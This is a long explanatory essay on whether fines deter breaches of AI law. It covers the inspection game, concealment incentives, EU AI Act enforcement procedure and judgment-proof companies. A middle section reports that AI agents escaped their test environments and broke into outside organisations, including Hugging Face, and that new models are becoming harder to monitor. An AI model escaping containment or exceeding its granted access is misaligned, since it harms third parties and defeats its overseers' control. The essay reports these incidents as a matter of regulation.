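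California's SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws apply these penalties only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of yearly revenue. The developer in the example, with a turnover of €20 billion, takes in that much in less than half an hour. Its maximum fine in the EU is about 600 times as large as a $1 million fine.

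A low cap can make detection almost irrelevant. If fines are capped at $1 million, a developer that skips a required $5 million safety evaluation saves money even if the state catches every breach. Under the EU's ceiling, a detection probability of just under 1% would be enough to cancel the saving. Yearly audits like those in Illinois should raise the chance of detection, but they can't make up for a fine smaller than what the developer saves.

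The state caps could still matter in two situations. First, many duties in these laws are cheap to meet, such as publishing a safety plan or filing a report, and $1 million is more than most companies would save by skipping them. Second, a court might count one course of conduct as many violations. If every late report were a separate violation, 20 of them could cost a company $20 million in California. New York City's law on hiring tools counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation, so its $1,500 maximum could in theory grow to more than $500,000 in a year.

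### When the authority reacts to the fine

The calculations so far treat the detection probability as independent of how vendors behave, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis, in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), called this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Police adjust their patrols to how many drivers speed, and an authority that inspects AI vendors similarly adjusts its inspections to how many vendors break the rules.

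The simplest version is the inspection game. A vendor decides whether to run a test that costs *c*, and the authority decides whether to inspect at a cost of *k*. Neither sees the other's choice first. If there is a breach, an inspection always reveals it, and the vendor pays a fine of *F*. Catching a breach is worth *b* to the authority, which can then stop the harm and show that it is doing its job. The table leaves out harm done before the inspection, since an inspection can't undo it.

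| | Authority inspects | Authority stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor tests | Vendor loses *c*, authority loses *k* | Vendor loses *c*, authority loses nothing |
| Vendor skips the test | Vendor loses *F*, authority gains *b* − *k* | Neither gains or loses anything further |

Assume *F* is larger than *c* and *b* is larger than *k*. If every vendor ran the test, the authority would have no reason to inspect, and vendors would start skipping it. If every vendor skipped the test, the authority would inspect them all, and testing would become worthwhile again. In the only stable outcome, some vendors test, the authority inspects some vendors, and neither side can do better by changing.

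Let *i* be the share of vendors that the authority inspects and *v* the share that skip the test. A vendor has no reason to prefer either choice when the test costs as much as the expected fine:

*c* = *iF*, so *i* = *c* / *F*.

The authority has no reason to prefer either choice when an inspection costs as much as it gains on average:

*k* = *vb*, so *v* = *k* / *b*.

A larger fine reduces the share of vendors the authority inspects, but not the share that skip the test. If the test costs €300,000 and the fine for skipping it is €6 million, the authority inspects 5% of vendors. If an inspection costs €50,000 and catching a breach is worth €500,000 to the authority, 10% of vendors skip the test. Doubling the fine to €12 million halves the inspection rate to 2.5%, but 10% of vendors still skip the test. With 1,000 vendors, the larger fine saves the authority 25 inspections, or €1.25 million,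 but doesn't benefit borrowers.

Tsebelis (1990) argued that heavier penalties leave offending unchanged under a wide variety of conditions, and Tsebelis's *Penalty and Crime* (1993) reached the same result with two other models of police and public. Spengler, who applies the game to corruption, notes that this departs sharply from Becker, who held that large fines combined with few inspections deter best.

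Which of them is right about AI depends largely on how the authority behaves. Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen objected in 1992 that Tsebelis's result relied on special assumptions, including that both sides move at the same time. If the law instead requires the authority to inspect 6% of vendors every year, whatever it expects to find, a fine of €6 million means that a vendor who skips the €300,000 test expects to pay €360,000, so all of them run it. The authority then has to keep paying for inspections that find nothing, like the inspector in Shavell's restaurant example.

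The result also changes if the authority has too few staff. If it can inspect at most 2% of vendors, a €6 million fine creates an expected penalty of only €120,000, and every vendor skips the test. With a €20 million fine, inspecting 1.5% is enough to reach the balance described above, and the violation rate falls from 100% to 10%. Many AI authorities are new and small, so this case may be the most realistic. Larger fines would reduce violations until these authorities had enough inspectors, and after that would mainly reduce the number of inspections needed.

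Officials might also value a large fine more than a small one, perhaps because it makes headlines. If catching a breach is worth €200,000 plus 5% of the fine to them, doubling the fine from €6 million to €12 million raises that value from €500,000 to €800,000 and lowers the violation rate from 10% to about 6%. *Does Punishment Matter?* revised the game to reflect mainly British research on criminal justice, and found that severity may affect offending after all. It also found that rewarding people who obey the law reduces offending more reliably than harsher punishment does.

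The game's most useful lesson for AI is probably the formula *v* = *k* / *b*. If a request for sample logs cost €5,000 and revealed as much as a €50,000 inspection, the violation rate would fall from 10% to 1% with the same fine. Record-keeping rules that make it cheap to check for breaches could therefore reduce violations more than raising the maximum fine would.

### How companies and parents have responded

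No study yet shows how AI companies respond to fines of different sizes, because authorities have imposed too few. The best evidence comes from other fields.

David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied workplace safety inspections that California had assigned at random in hazardous industries. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. They found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or drove firms out of business.

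Because the state chose the workplaces at random, the study is strong evidence that a visit makes a workplace safer. It is weaker evidence about fines, because both groups faced the same laws and the same threat of inspection, and the study measured the combined effect of a visit and any advice, orders and penalties that came with it. The vendor might respond in much the same way if it had honestly overlooked the employment-gap fault, since an inspector could point it out. But safety inspectors can recognize known hazards, such as an unguarded saw, and researchers can count injured workers' claims. AI inspectors have no comparable list of hazards, and a wrongly refused borrower leaves no record of an injury.

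*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. There was no such increase at the four centres without a fine.

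Staff noticed every late parent, so poor detection can't explain the result. Parents may have stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for the extra time. They may also have learned that the worst consequence of being late was a small charge. Either explanation should worry a legislature that sets a very low cap, because a developer that once feared for its reputation might come to treat $1 million as the price of a late report.

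The experiment is only weak evidence that this will happen. It covered ten centres and introduced a small fine where there had been none, so it doesn't suggest that raising a fine from €6 million to €15 million would backfire. Parents were also responding to teachers they saw every day. A company with a legal department is more likely to have calculated the cost of a breach from the start. Breaching AI law can also lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

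Environmental regulation offers a more encouraging example. In the United States around 1980, inspectors rarely visited polluting firms and seldom fined the violators they found, yet most firms seemed to comply. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation for this pattern, which became known as the Harrington paradox. A regulator can treat firms with a good record leniently and put violators on a list for frequent inspection and harsher penalties. Firms then comply mainly to stay off the list.

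The same approach could compensate for a low cap on AI fines. Suppose a vendor caught breaking the rules pays €1 million and then spends five years on a watch list, where extra audits and paperwork cost it €1 million a year. Being caught then costs €6 million in total, so even with a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of a breach matches the €300,000 price of the test. The authority would have to maintain the extra scrutiny for all five years, and vendors would have to believe that it will.

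The paradox may be partly an illusion. Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle (2006) found in Norwegian data that minor violations, which brought only mild sanctions, were common. Serious violations, for which firms faced a credible threat of harsh punishment, were rarer, as Becker would have predicted. Reported compliance may also exceed actual compliance when inspectors miss violations, as New York City's officials probably did with hiring tools. An AI authority that sees few violations should therefore check the quality of its inspections before concluding that companies obey the law without much threat of a fine.

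### Do large fines encourage concealment?

Critics argue that large fines give companies more reason to hide what went wrong, and they are partly right. In the earlier example, poor logs cut the chance of a penalty from 18% to 2%, so hiding a breach saves a company 16% of the fine on average. That is €800,000 for a €5 million fine, €2.4 million for a €15 million fine, and €96 million for a developer facing a €600 million fine.

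Suppose a vendor that skips its tests can hide the breach for €1 million, for instance by rebuilding its records and paying off an employee. If the fine is €5 million, hiding the breach isn't worth the cost, and the vendor expects to pay €900,000 in penalties. If the fine is €15 million, the vendor spends €1 million to hide the breach and still expects to pay €300,000 in penalties, for a total of €1.3 million. Tripling the fine therefore raises the vendor's expected cost by less than half.

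| Cost of the tests | With a €5 million fine | With a €15 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| €300,000 | Vendor runs them | Vendor runs them |
| €1.1 million | Vendor skips them openly | Vendor runs them |
| €2 million | Vendor skips them openly | Vendor skips them and hides it |

A larger fine never makes a breach cheaper, and it persuades some vendors to comply. But it also leads the most reluctant vendors to hide their breaches, so an authority may learn of the harm years later or not at all. Whether a larger fine is worthwhile depends on how many vendors would respond each way, which nobody knows for AI.

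Smaller fines wouldn't remove a company's motive to hide faults. Cruise filed incomplete reports even though its fines were small compared with the loss of its permits. An AI company that fears losing customers has a reason to hide a fault even where the law sets no fine.

A better reply to the objection is to raise the fine for concealment, because the AI Act sets a lower ceiling for lying to officials than for the original breach. Suppose an official asks the vendor whether it ran the tests, and an honest answer leads to the maximum fine of €15 million. A false answer adds at most €7.5 million. If the authority discovers the lie with probability *q*, lying costs at most *q* × €22.5 million on average, so it is cheaper than honesty whenever *q* is below two-thirds. For the lender, whose ceilings are €30 million for the breach and €10 million for the lie, the threshold is three-quarters.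 A legislature worried about concealment would probably set a higher ceiling for lying than for the original breach. The rules for general-purpose models come closer to this, because misleading the Commission or refusing it access to a model carries the same 3% ceiling as other breaches.

The authority can also rely on evidence that the company doesn't control. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a vendor already keeps its system only as easy to check as its buyers require, so a larger fine can't make it harder to check. In their worked example with high switching costs, doubling the penalty roughly halves the chance of harm, much as raising the minimum auditability did. This result depends on buyers enforcing that minimum, because otherwise a vendor could respond to a larger fine by keeping worse records.

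Burnat and Davidson also consider penalties based on outcomes instead of evidence from the vendor. If a credit bureau's figures showed that a lender refused far more creditworthy people after buying a new system, the vendor might owe a payment whether or not its logs revealed why. Vendors could not easily escape such a penalty by deleting records. But it would punish some vendors unfairly, since refusals can rise for reasons unrelated to the software, such as a recession.

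A company that did nothing wrong at first is the most tempted to conceal a fault. A vendor may run every required test, sell the system, and find the employment-gap fault a year later. A fine for the fault itself would give the vendor a strong reason to repair the system quietly. If the law fines only skipped tests and failures to report, the vendor can disclose the fault without owing the state anything. Large fines are therefore safer when they punish a company for failing to look for faults or report them than when they punish it for the faults it finds.

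## From a request for information to a fine that is paid

A company pays a fine only if the authority follows the required procedure, wins any appeal and finds assets to collect from. In the loan example, national authorities would pursue the vendor and the lender under their own procedural law, which varies between countries. The European Commission would pursue the developer under the AI Act and Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which it adopted on 20 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

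Suppose the developer changes its model in March 2029 but does not update the technical information it owes to companies building on the model. The vendor notices that the model now treats employment gaps differently and complains to the AI Office.

### How the Commission investigates a developer

The AI Office will probably start by requesting information, such as the history of changes to the model. If the developer does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the developer for not responding, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains. Article 101 of the Act caps such a fine at the usual 3% of turnover, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives the cap as 1%.

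If the documents leave doubts, the Office can test the model itself, with the same access powers as an auditor working for the Commission. It must first consult the AI Board, a committee of national representatives.

The Office can also hold a structured dialogue, a formal exchange in which the developer explains its tests and safeguards. The Act allows this before a request for information or access to the model, and before the Commission demands changes. If the model poses a systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), the developer can offer commitments during the dialogue to reduce that risk, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. This is much faster than a fine, but it doesn't establish whether the developer broke the law.

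In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. It must have evidence that at first sight shows a breach, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Missing documentation would be unlikely to qualify, but a model that was helping criminals break into hospitals might.

The Commission can do all of this before it opens formal proceedings. Opening them means that it is considering a fine. If it finds no grounds for one, it must close the proceedings with a decision. Because the vendor's complaint started the case, the Commission would have to hear the vendor before closing them. It can reopen a closed case if, for instance, the developer gave it misleading information.

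### The developer's defence

Before it can fine the developer, the Commission has to put its case in writing and let the developer answer.

| Safeguard | Rule | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary findings | The Commission must send its objections before it decides | The developer, from a penalty for something it never had a chance to dispute |
| Written reply | At least 21 days and at most 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence | The developer's chance to correct mistakes; the page limit protects officials from a flood of paper |
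| Access to the file | The developer sees the documents that the findings mention, with secrets removed; named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see nearly everything else | The developer, from evidence that nobody on its side can test |
| Confidentiality | Whoever supplied a document can mark business secrets, and has at least a week to object before the Commission discloses them | Complainants, competitors and the developer itself |
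| Time limits | Five years to impose a fine, ten at most | Companies, from cases so old that nobody can reconstruct the facts |
| Court review | Judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine | The developer, from errors by an authority that both investigates and decides |

The 50-page limit is generous. At the maximum of 4,700 characters a page, it allows about 39,000 English words. The three-week deadline may be a bigger problem. If the findings rely on thousands of test runs, the developer will want to repeat some of them, and reconstructing the vendor's old settings may take days. The developer can ask for more time but must give reasons.

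The developer's access to the file is also limited. If the vendor gives the Commission confidential test results, the developer's outside experts can read them but can't show them to its engineers, who know the model best. The experts have a week to request a version that the developer itself may read, but the Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases. This drawback seems acceptable because it protects complainants, who would otherwise hesitate to hand over anything sensitive.

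The developer has no right to see the Commission's internal documents, even when those documents contain the only record of a test. The regulation allows the Commission to disclose what it needs to prove a breach, but it would be fairer, and safer in court, for the Commission to put the complete test record in the file every time.

If the Commission imposes a fine, the developer has two months to challenge it in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

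### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Each investigative step restarts the five years, including a request for information, a request for access to the model, an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The period ends after ten years at the latest if the Commission has not imposed a fine.

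Suppose the developer finally supplies the missing information on 1 March 2030.

| What the Commission does | Last day for a fine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 March 2035 |
| Requests information on 1 February 2033 | 1 February 2038 |
| Also opens proceedings on 1 December 2037 | 1 March 2040, because of the ten-year limit |

The restarts prevent a developer from escaping a fine by answering slowly, and the outer limit prevents the Commission from prolonging a case indefinitely by sending a letter every few years. Time spent in court doesn't count. If the Commission had two years left when a company challenged its fine, and judges annulled the fine four years later over a procedural mistake, the Commission would still have two years to impose a new one.

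Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. That period also restarts whenever the Commission, or a member state acting for it, takes a step to enforce payment.

### The letters of August and October 2026

The Commission acquired these powers on 2 August 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The Commission was already discussing cybersecurity with both companies, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

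The evidence suggests that the first formal requests went out in two rounds of letters. Press reports link them to different dates (late August, 1 September and October) and could easily be read as describing a single round.

The first letters went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its author, Mätzler, is well placed to know, as a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. On 26 August, Euractiv reported that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. The same day, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cited a spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission had already sent the letters when it spoke about them on 1 September, the date given in AFP's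 *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Euractiv reported that the Commission asked the 30 or more companies about copyright. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside testers, and how they monitored use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients. She said that some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were part of this round.

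In October, the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. The Swiss news site Inside IT reported on 12 October that the Commission was demanding answers, in *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) two days later. Citing the Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

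Some of the confusion probably comes from a speech Virkkunen gave in Dublin on 14 October. She listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were the subjects of the August letters, and reporters connected them with the break-ins. The Commission's questions to the two companies were more specific. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk summarised these questions only in late November, so some may come from a later follow-up.

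Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. But according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, then, there were no formal proceedings, preliminary findings or fines, although several headlines had already referred to an EU investigation.

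### Does the Act cover an escape from a test?

Before the Commission can fine either company, it has to show that the AI Act applied to what happened. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory. An agent's accidental escape from a simulated test doesn't fit that description well.

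Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that somebody had put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays both sides from Euronews, reports that the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

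Scannell has the better argument on the wording. The exemption depends on when an activity takes place, not on its effects, and it doesn't include the official's test of market impact. The virus comparison gives a reason to hold somebody responsible for an escape, but it doesn't show that this law does so.

The Commission can argue from the law's purpose, which EU courts often take seriously. Read literally, the exemption would let a company keep a powerful model in testing for a year, accidentally release it onto other people's servers and owe nothing under the Act. The Act's preamble also gives the Commission some support, saying that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. That last condition suggests the drafters cared about effects outside the company.

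The Commission might do better with a narrower case. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, so a developer has to start assessing risks before selling the model. This argument works for a model that later goes on the market, but less well for the model behind about 95% of OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI said it never intended to release that model.

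The Commission could also look at how the companies handle the models they do sell. Suppose OpenAI tested a commercial model in the environment that the research model escaped from. The escape would be evidence that the company's security and risk assessment were inadequate for the commercial model, and the Commission wouldn't have to claim authority over the research model.

Timing is another reason to take this approach. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. The companies' duties already applied, but OpenAI could argue that EU law forbids a penalty that did not yet exist when the conduct took place. That argument would be weaker for poor security that continued into the autumn.

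### Who does the work

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Earlier that year, Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported.

These numbers are small for the work involved. Three people spent six days on METR's inquiry at OpenAI and still had to delegate most of the reading to a model. A Commission case would need far more work, because every finding has to survive a challenge by the developer's lawyers. If each case occupied six members of the evaluation unit for a year, one case against OpenAI and one against Anthropic would take up a third of the unit. The other 24 members would have to cover every new model from dozens of providers.

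The Office can get help from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's page on the panel, the Commission can appoint members to evaluate a model without a further selection procedure, and it called a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss of control. Most members have academic jobs, though, so they can't replace permanent staff.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to support the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what developers say about themselves, because the most demanding duties rest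 on the developers' own declarations. This second request may matter more, since the strength of a fine on a frontier developer depends on the technical evidence for it.

Still, the AI Office has one advantage over national authorities. Few companies build frontier models, so a unit of 36 could know each of them well, while a national authority may have to supervise hundreds of vendors and lenders. In March 2026 the Commission listed contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, though a missing entry doesn't prove that a country has no authority. The high-risk rules apply only from December 2027, so the other states have time to catch up.

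If detection rates differ between national authorities, an average for the whole EU would be misleading. Suppose that vendors are spread evenly over the 27 countries, that eight authorities each catch 17% of breaches and that the other 19 catch none. The average detection probability is then about 5%. With a €6 million fine, that average would be just enough to cancel the €300,000 gain from skipping the test for employment gaps, but vendors in the 19 countries would never be fined and would keep the whole gain.

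### From the decision to the payment

The European Commission has not yet fined a model provider under the AI Act, so the best guide to how long a case might take is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under that law in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, a case against OpenAI that opened in January 2027 would end in a fine around the start of 2029.

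Appeals can take much longer. In 2009, the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion under competition law. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017, the General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice confirmed the annulment in 2024. Most appeals end sooner, but a company with good lawyers can reasonably hope to make an appeal last several years.

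A company that appeals a Commission fine must normally pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee, so the Commission can collect the fine if the company loses. National authorities may have no such protection. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. It has imposed more than €4 billion in fines since 2020, and by early 2026 it had collected about €20 million, or 0.5% of the total.

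The Irish regulator can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, and companies have appealed against most of the largest ones. In early 2026, WhatsApp was still fighting a €225 million fine from 2021. The 0.5% therefore reflects delays more than lost cases. If the regulator wins its cases, companies should eventually pay most of the money.

But delay also weakens deterrence. Besides the detection probability *p* and the fine *F*, let *s* be the chance that the fine survives in court, *t* the years until payment and *r* the yearly return that the company earns on its money in the meantime. In today's money, a company that breaks the rules expects to pay

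*p* × *s* × *F* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ.

With *p* at 5% and a fine of €6 million, the vendor expects to pay €300,000 if payment is certain and immediate. If the fine has an 80% chance of surviving appeal, and the vendor pays after four years while earning 8% a year, the expected payment is worth only about €176,000 today. The fine would have to be about €10.2 million to bring that back to €300,000, and the law may cap it at €6 million. Charging 8% interest during the appeal would raise the figure to €240,000.

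### Fines on Clearview AI and OpenAI

Some companies don't pay even after losing. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet to build a search engine for identifying people. Several European privacy authorities fined it.

| Authority | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
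| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring the earlier order | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines add up to €95.7 million. Clearview argued that EU law did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU. It also contested the British fine, which a tribunal overturned in 2023. In October 2025, a higher tribunal ruled that British privacy law did cover the company and sent the case back. That month, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, saying that the company had ignored the EU authorities' decisions.

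An EU authority can seize a bank account in Milan, but has great difficulty collecting from a company whose assets are all in New York, because American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines. The Dutch authority therefore said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. That could work even if the company never opens a European office, since directors may want to travel or invest in Europe.

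The developer in the loan example couldn't copy Clearview, because it earns money from European customers and presumably wants to keep doing so. A small company that offers a model over the internet and has no staff or assets in the EU might be able to. The AI Act requires most model providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. This gives the AI Office someone to contact, but the representative may not have the money to pay a fine.

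Italy's privacy authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform people properly. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

The same authority had achieved more with an earlier order. At the end of March 2023, it told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. About four weeks later, the service returned with clearer privacy notices, a question about the user's age and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Some people thought these changes were not enough, but users got them 20 months before the authority announced the fine.

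### Taking a model off the market

The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order works even if the developer has no assets in the EU, as long as it wants to sell there, and it can cost the developer more than a fine. If a quarter of the developer's €20 billion turnover comes from the EU, six weeks off the market would cost it roughly €580 million in sales, close to the maximum fine of €600 million.

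The damage also falls on the vendor, whose loan system stops working without the developer's model, and on every other company whose products are built on it. The developer knows that the Commission would hesitate to cause such disruption over missing documents, so it may not take the threat seriously. An order that forbids only new sales, or gives customers three months to switch, would be more believable.

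Withdrawal is also much easier to check for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Officials can try to use it from an address in the EU and see whether it responds. If the developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and an order to the developer can only stop further downloads from its own site.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates it. On 14 October 2026, the FTC demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report, so its past orders may become relevant to frontier developers too.

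The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had misled users about facial recognition, used their photos to develop the technology, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum paid no money, but it had to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had derived from users' pictures, and any models or algorithms it had built with them.

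Such an order removes the gain without anybody having to estimate it. A company that illegally trains a model for €10 million loses the model, whereas a fine of €5 million would leave it with a profit. But the company loses little if the model is already out of date. Everalbum's business was by then operating under the name Paravision, which said its newest model did not use Ever users' data.

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, concerned how the company used facial recognition as well as the data involved. Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images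 and any models made from them, and tell other companies that had received the data to do the same.

Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy, so a large fine would have taken money partly from its creditors. The ban did not depend on the company having money. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so nobody will know whether it would have obeyed the ban for the full five years.

A ban on using a system is easier to check than an order to delete a model. An inspector can visit a store, look at the cameras and ask the staff what happens when the system raises an alert. After a deletion order, an inspector may find nothing to examine, whether the company deleted the model or hid a copy. A copy is easy to hide because a model with a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Everalbum had to confirm its deletions in a sworn statement. Whoever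 signs such a statement can be punished for lying, but the statement doesn't prove that the deletions took place.

An authority can improve its chances by demanding a list of every place where the company stored the model, including backups, and comparing it with the storage provider's bills and access records. It can question the engineers separately. It can also test the company's next product with the fingerprinting methods investigators use to identify a model, since a close match would suggest somebody had kept the old one. A company that used the old model's answers to train a new one would be harder to catch, so the order should also cover models derived from the old one.

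If a company has to delete only some of its training data, retraining a large model without the disputed photos may cost millions, so the company may prefer "unlearning", a cheaper adjustment meant to remove the photos' influence. Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that training with or without a given record can lead to practically the same model, so nobody can prove from the finished model alone that the company removed a record. The auditor would have to check the training process, using logs that the company may have kept itself.

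For the loan system, an order to stop using the faulty version until it has been repaired and tested would probably be enough. The lender's logs and the credit bureau's figures would show whether the lender was still refusing applicants with employment gaps. A copy of the old version stored at the vendor's office would harm nobody unless a lender used it again.

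## Harms that fines do not deter

The lender and the vendor could pay for the harm their loan system caused, but a developer whose model caused a catastrophe might not be able to. Fines also fail to deter some companies that can pay.

### A company that cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell analysed injurers whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. A $100,000 judgment deters someone with $30,000 no more than a $30,000 judgment does, because either would take everything they have.

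Suppose a company worth €300 million is about to release a model with a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing €10 billion in harm. A €2 million precaution would remove the risk.

| | For society | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | €10 billion | €300 million |
| Expected loss without the precaution | €10 million | €0.3 million |
| Cost of the precaution | €2 million | €2 million |
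| Is the precaution worth it? | Yes | No |

A €100 billion fine would change nothing in the right-hand column. If the precaution costs *c* and removes an accident risk of *a*, a company with assets *y* that might do harm *h* takes the precaution only when

*c* < *a* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*).

The company would need assets of more than €2 billion before a €2 million precaution paid for itself.

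Such a company also takes on too many risky projects. If no precaution existed, the company would release the model to earn €5 million despite €10 million of expected harm. In Shavell's example, an electricity company builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses because the company has only $100 million to lose.

A legal ceiling on fines has the same effect on a rich company. The large developer in the loan example could be fined at most €600 million under the AI Act. If the authority fined it only after an accident, the expected fine would be €0.6 million, and the developer too would save money by skipping the precaution. Claims for damages might make the precaution worth taking, but only if the victims could prove their case.

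### Irreversible, delayed and untraceable harm

A fine can deter irreversible harm if the company can pay it and expects to. But if the authority sets the fine too low, it can't undo the resulting harm. An authority that sets too low a fine for faulty loan software will see more faulty software and can raise the fine. If it sets too low a fine for a model that helps someone start a pandemic, it will find out only after the pandemic has started.

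Fines also deter less when the harm appears years later. Suppose a company expects to pay a €100 million fine in 20 years and earns 8% a year on its money until then. The fine is equivalent to paying about €21 million today. If companies of its kind also have a 5% chance of failing each year, only 36% of them will still exist to pay, and the expected cost falls to about €8 million in today's money. The managers who made the decision will probably have left by then, and the legal time limit for a fine may have passed.

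Regulators cannot fine some operators, because they are abroad or because nobody can trace the system to them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists had treated injurers who cannot pay and injurers who are never caught as the same problem, though the remedies differ. A larger fine can make up for a low chance of being caught if the offender has the money, but it adds no deterrence for an offender who would lose everything to a smaller one. An anonymous criminal running an open-weight model on a rented server may be both hard to catch and unable to pay.

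### When being first is worth more than the fine

A company may break a rule even if it is rich, traceable and certain to be fined. Suppose two developers are competing for a market worth €100 billion to the winner, and one believes that six weeks of safety testing would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 48%. The delay would cost it €2 billion on average. The maximum fine is €600 million, and a six-week withdrawal from the EU market would cost about €580 million more in lost sales. The total penalty would be below €1.2 billion, which is less than the cost of the delay.

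If both developers had to wait six weeks, neither would fall behind, and each would lose little from the delay. Each might therefore welcome a rule requiring the wait, but would break it if it expected the other to do so. A fine can make both wait, but only if it exceeds €2 billion and each developer believes that the other will face it.

### Why a fine doesn't deter an AI agent

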